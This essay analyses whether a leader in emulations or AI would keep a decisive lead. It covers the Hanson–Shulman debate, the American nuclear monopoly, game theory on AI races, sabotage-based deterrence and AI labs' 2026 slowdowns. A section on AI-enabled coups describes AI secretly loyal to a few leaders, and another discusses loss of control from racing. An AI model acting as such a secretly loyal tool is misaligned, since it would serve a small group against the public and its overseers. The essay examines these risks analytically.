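In the scenario Hanson described there, some project would start selling emulations once it could scan members of a profession and run the emulations for much less than that profession's wages. He thought the owners could hardly resist such vast revenue, even though selling would risk leaks and regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product.

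Shulman expected a sale to end the seller's monopoly, and he also doubted that the profits would be worth having. He thought emulations would drive human wages below subsistence, outnumber people and upset the balance of military power. A chief executive who expected a sale to have these effects would have little use for the money.

Anthropic has twice put off selling a model. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the firm finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic also held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that this delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month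 model lead".

A single firm can forgo the revenue from a product for a while, but a whole industry will find that much harder. If five firms had the same product and each independently had a 70 percent chance of holding it back, the chance that all five would do so is about 17 percent. Amodei told TIME that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race in 2022, but the race began anyway.

Firms can also sell access to their models without handing over the models themselves. This weakens Shulman's argument that a firm must choose between keeping its monopoly and earning revenue, although rivals can still train their own models on the answers.

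### Would governments step in?

Shulman very much doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood emulations would leave them in private hands. He thought governments were more likely to let citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson answered that emulations were nothing like nuclear weapons, which are only good for war, and that firms and countries would adopt emulations for the same reason they adopt any cheaper technology.

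Neither forecast describes 2026 very well. No government has nationalised a leading AI firm, but the US government has intervened in what the firms sell and study, as with the NSA's request to pause research on breaking encryption. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. An order like that reduces the firm's sales and keeps some of the gains inside the country without the government owning the firm.

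Hanson objected most strongly to the idea that a leading power would disarm or kill everyone else. He compared Shulman's comments to the rants of Dr. Strangelove, the mad nuclear strategist of the 1964 film. He thought Shulman assumed that everyone would expect total war and therefore fight one, and told him to imagine people who thought the chance of war was low. Hanson argued that wars do happen but are rare and becoming rarer.

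James Miller replied that war is rare because it seldom pays, but wrote that more than a third of men die in warfare among the Yanomamö of Brazil. Shulman said the powerful usually spare the weak because they can trade with them or tax them, and neither works once the weak cannot earn enough to live on. He thought peace was possible but would take either treaties backed by inspection or trust in the leader's motives, and he preferred treaties.

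Hanson was right that fear of an attack can cause one. But how much countries have to fear also depends on how fast the leader is moving. A country that expects to be defenceless in a year has a much stronger reason to attack than one that will have the same technology by then. Yudkowsky argued that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed, and concluded that anyone who predicted an exception had to give reasons for it.

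### A cartel of copies

Ordinary cartels break up because each member can gain by cheating. Shulman thought a project's millions of loyal copies would stay united because they would start with exactly the same aims. They could buy up computers in several countries, lobby governments and hire people to do physical work. If a state ran the project, he thought the result could be a singleton with that state's values.

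Hanson expected copies to quarrel. He also thought a profit-seeking firm would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power rather than their loyalty. Shulman answered that a cartel earns more than competing workers, so even a greedy chief executive would want loyal copies, perhaps of close friends or family.

If a project made a million copies of a selfish engineer, each copy would want pay and computing time for itself, and any of them could gain by selling the project's secrets. Shulman's cartel therefore needs people who care more about a cause than about which copy benefits. Such people exist, but a project would have to find them and be sure of their motives.

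Similarity among workers helps with secrecy but makes a failure worse. Suppose each of a million workers has a one-in-a-million chance of betraying the project in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 63 percent. If they are copies who all react alike, the chance falls to one in a million, but they would all betray the project at once. Real copies would fall between these two cases, because their work would give them different experiences. Restoring them from backups, as Shulman proposed, would remove those differences along with whatever they had learned.

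The quarrels Hanson describes are therefore likely over a period of years, but a cartel that expected to win within months might not need to stay together that long. Copies of today's language models diverge less than emulated people would, since a firm can start any number of them from the same parameters for each task. But having the same parameters does not guarantee that the copies share the same aims or are loyal to the firm.

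### The American nuclear monopoly

Despite Hanson's objection to the comparison, the atomic bomb is the best historical test of what a front-runner does with a weapon nobody else has. The American monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. The United States hoarded the bomb, and in 1946 Congress cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build it. In June of that year, the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled nuclear materials everywhere and could carry out inspections and punish violators. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

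Spying and the Soviet Union's own work together ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors. The United States also overestimated its lead. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

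The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to dominate the world, partly because it couldn't. It had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in the middle of 1946 and about fifty in the middle of 1948, and only about thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

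American leaders also chose restraint. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air instead of attacking. By 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. Some American officers and officials publicly called for a preventive war, but Truman's government rejected the idea.

The American nuclear monopoly supports Hanson, because the United States had an enormous advantage in weapons and did not disarm the Soviet Union. Shulman can point out that the state controlled the technology from the beginning and did not sell it to anyone. The bomb could not design better bombs or run factories, so four years of monopoly did not give the United States a widening lead in everything else, as an AI that did research might. The case tells us little about how a government would behave if it could win with almost no loss or expense,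 because Truman's government could not.

### The case for racing

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known modern argument for seeking a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to decide the military balance, so he wanted the United States to build it first. He also thought a healthy lead would help with safety, because the leader could "cash in" part of it by spending extra months on alignment, and could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

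In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, that it could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost, and that it would care enough about safety to use its lead to improve it. They also think China does not yet appear to be racing.

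Loss of control is a more basic problem for this plan, because an owner gains no advantage from an AI it cannot control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task, makes loss of control more likely. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI has half as long to help with safety research before a more capable one replaces it. Work on the laws and treaties needed to deal with misuse or war does not speed up to match.

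Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice of whether to race as a game between two countries. The table first shows what one country gets according to supporters of racing. It then shows the same table after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of the values, one because racing is dangerous and the other because winning may not bring a decisive advantage.

| What the country does | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
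|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

With the original payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say their changes make this no longer true. But racing is still never worse, and it is better if the rival races. If the rival races with probability p, racing is worth 3 − 2p and holding back is worth 3 − 3p. A country that sees even a small chance of its rival racing should therefore race.

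Their conclusion also depends on the claim that racing provokes the rival to race. Suppose the rival has a 90 percent chance of racing if the country races. Racing is then worth 1.2, and holding back is better if it lowers the rival's chance of racing to below 60 percent. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, so this threshold is illustrative. The better choice depends on how much one country's restraint would influence the other, which nobody has measured.

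The answer also changes if a race in which both sides lose control is worse than losing to the rival. If the value of both racing falls from 1 to −1, racing is worth 3 − 4p, and holding back is better if there is any chance the rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility in a footnote but leave it out of their matrix. Much of the disagreement about racing is over whether an AI catastrophe is both likely and worse than domination by a rival.

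### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang propose another way to stop a front-runner, which they call mutually assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to build superintelligence alone, others would disrupt the project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would try. Such deterrence would limit any state's lead to what its rivals would tolerate.

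The plan becomes more dangerous as the milder methods stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that well-funded projects will guard their buildings better and may use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. If sabotage and hacking fail, only missile strikes are left, and the countries concerned have nuclear weapons. A state might also strike because it wrongly believed that a data centre was training a dangerous model. Algorithms and chips would keep improving until a project no longer needed a large, visible data centre.

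Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war over something as apparently harmless as training software, though they think it more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Their doubt gets some support from the 1940s, when the United States did not attack Soviet nuclear plants even while the Soviet Union had no bomb with which to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

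### Who inside the project would hold the power?

A country's lead might in practice belong to the few people who control its best AI. In 2008 Shulman considered the ten thousand most senior members of North Korea's ruling party. He would not be surprised if they kept the future's resources instead of sharing them with everybody, when keeping them meant living millions of times better. He thought a group that began with noble intentions might drift toward the same choice.

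Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, applies this worry to AI firms and governments. People who seize power have always needed the help of soldiers, police and officials, and many coups have failed because those people refused. Leaders whose AI could do this work would not need their help. The danger is greatest if the AI is loyal to particular leaders, perhaps secretly, or if only a few people can use its most powerful abilities.

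At present a small group would struggle to seize power with a lead in AI. Several firms have models of nearly equal ability, and armies still consist mostly of people, so a few months' lead in software would not be enough to defeat a country's soldiers. This protection weakens if armed forces replace soldiers with AI to keep up with a foreign rival, so a race can make a coup easier in the country that wins it. Measures against coups can also conflict with measures against other misuse, because wide access to powerful AI stops a small group from monopolising it but also helps criminals.

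### What the leading firms did in 2026

The leaders began to slow down in September. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* that OpenAI had paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before offering it to a limited group, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. On September 12 Amodei called on the whole industry to "pace the frontier". Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

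On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone. These steps affect Anthropic's lead in different ways.

Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considers this substantial because American firms are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could halve its lead unless the rival waits too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

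Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones, except for work on safety. This narrows its lead too, but only slightly for now, since it can keep using the older model for research. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster, Anthropic loses less than three days' work, measured at the old speed, by waiting two weeks. If the model doubles the pace, it loses 14 days' work. The rule therefore matters more as AI takes over more of the research, and Amodei compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. He wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. That would narrow the American firms' lead over China without changing their order.

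By contrast, the pause on general release of new frontier models, which lasts until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, probably widens its lead in capability over followers. Rivals cannot distil an unreleased model, and Anthropic can use it for its own research once the two weeks are over. The pause also costs the firm revenue and delays its customers' gains. Although Amodei's stated reason is safety, the result resembles the hoarding that Shulman expected from a firm interested only in profit.

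Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, that the firm had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Another critic, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, warned in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules for frontier developers let established firms write the law and shut others out. Expensive audits could have that effect, but a waiting period that applies only to frontier models would leave followers free to catch up.

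Anthropic's delay is a small example of what Aschenbrenner meant by cashing in a lead, and it shows the limits of his plan. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the Americans are at most a year ahead of China. He therefore pairs the slowdown with measures to slow China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. These measures would widen the American lead, which the slowdown would then use up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei calls a pause undesirable without saying whether he would still object if every country joined it.

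### The letter on open weights

In July much of the industry had argued for spreading AI more widely. The White House was debating how to respond to advanced Chinese models, and many firms feared restrictions on open-weight models in general. On July 24 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Its 25 original signers included Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*).

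OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI joined within three days, leaving Anthropic as the only major AI developer that had not signed, according to G. Raymond (2026) of the Japanese site ASCII. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatory organisations by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

The signers argued that competition "keeps the gains of AI broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) prints most of the text. Firms, universities and public bodies could adapt a free model without training their own, and would not depend on one supplier. The signers also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and they defended distillation as legitimate, as Ergocun (2026) describes in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace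 open weight models*. They accepted that open weights carry risks. A developer that finds a dangerous ability after release cannot take the model back, which is the main argument for Anthropic's caution.

If the letter helps prevent restrictions, it narrows the leaders' advantage, because followers keep their free models and the right to learn from others' answers. But the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and still keep their best models closed.

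Many signers also have a commercial reason to want AI to spread. Lü Qian (2026) of the Chinese business outlet Yicai points out that open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on developing such models over five years. Microsoft gets an alternative to relying on OpenAI, Meta can undercut rivals that charge for access, and investors' start-ups avoid the cost of training. For these companies, giving AI away can be more profitable than selling it. Hanson expected front-runners to spread AI by selling it, but here companies that profit in other ways are spreading it, against the interests of some front-runners.
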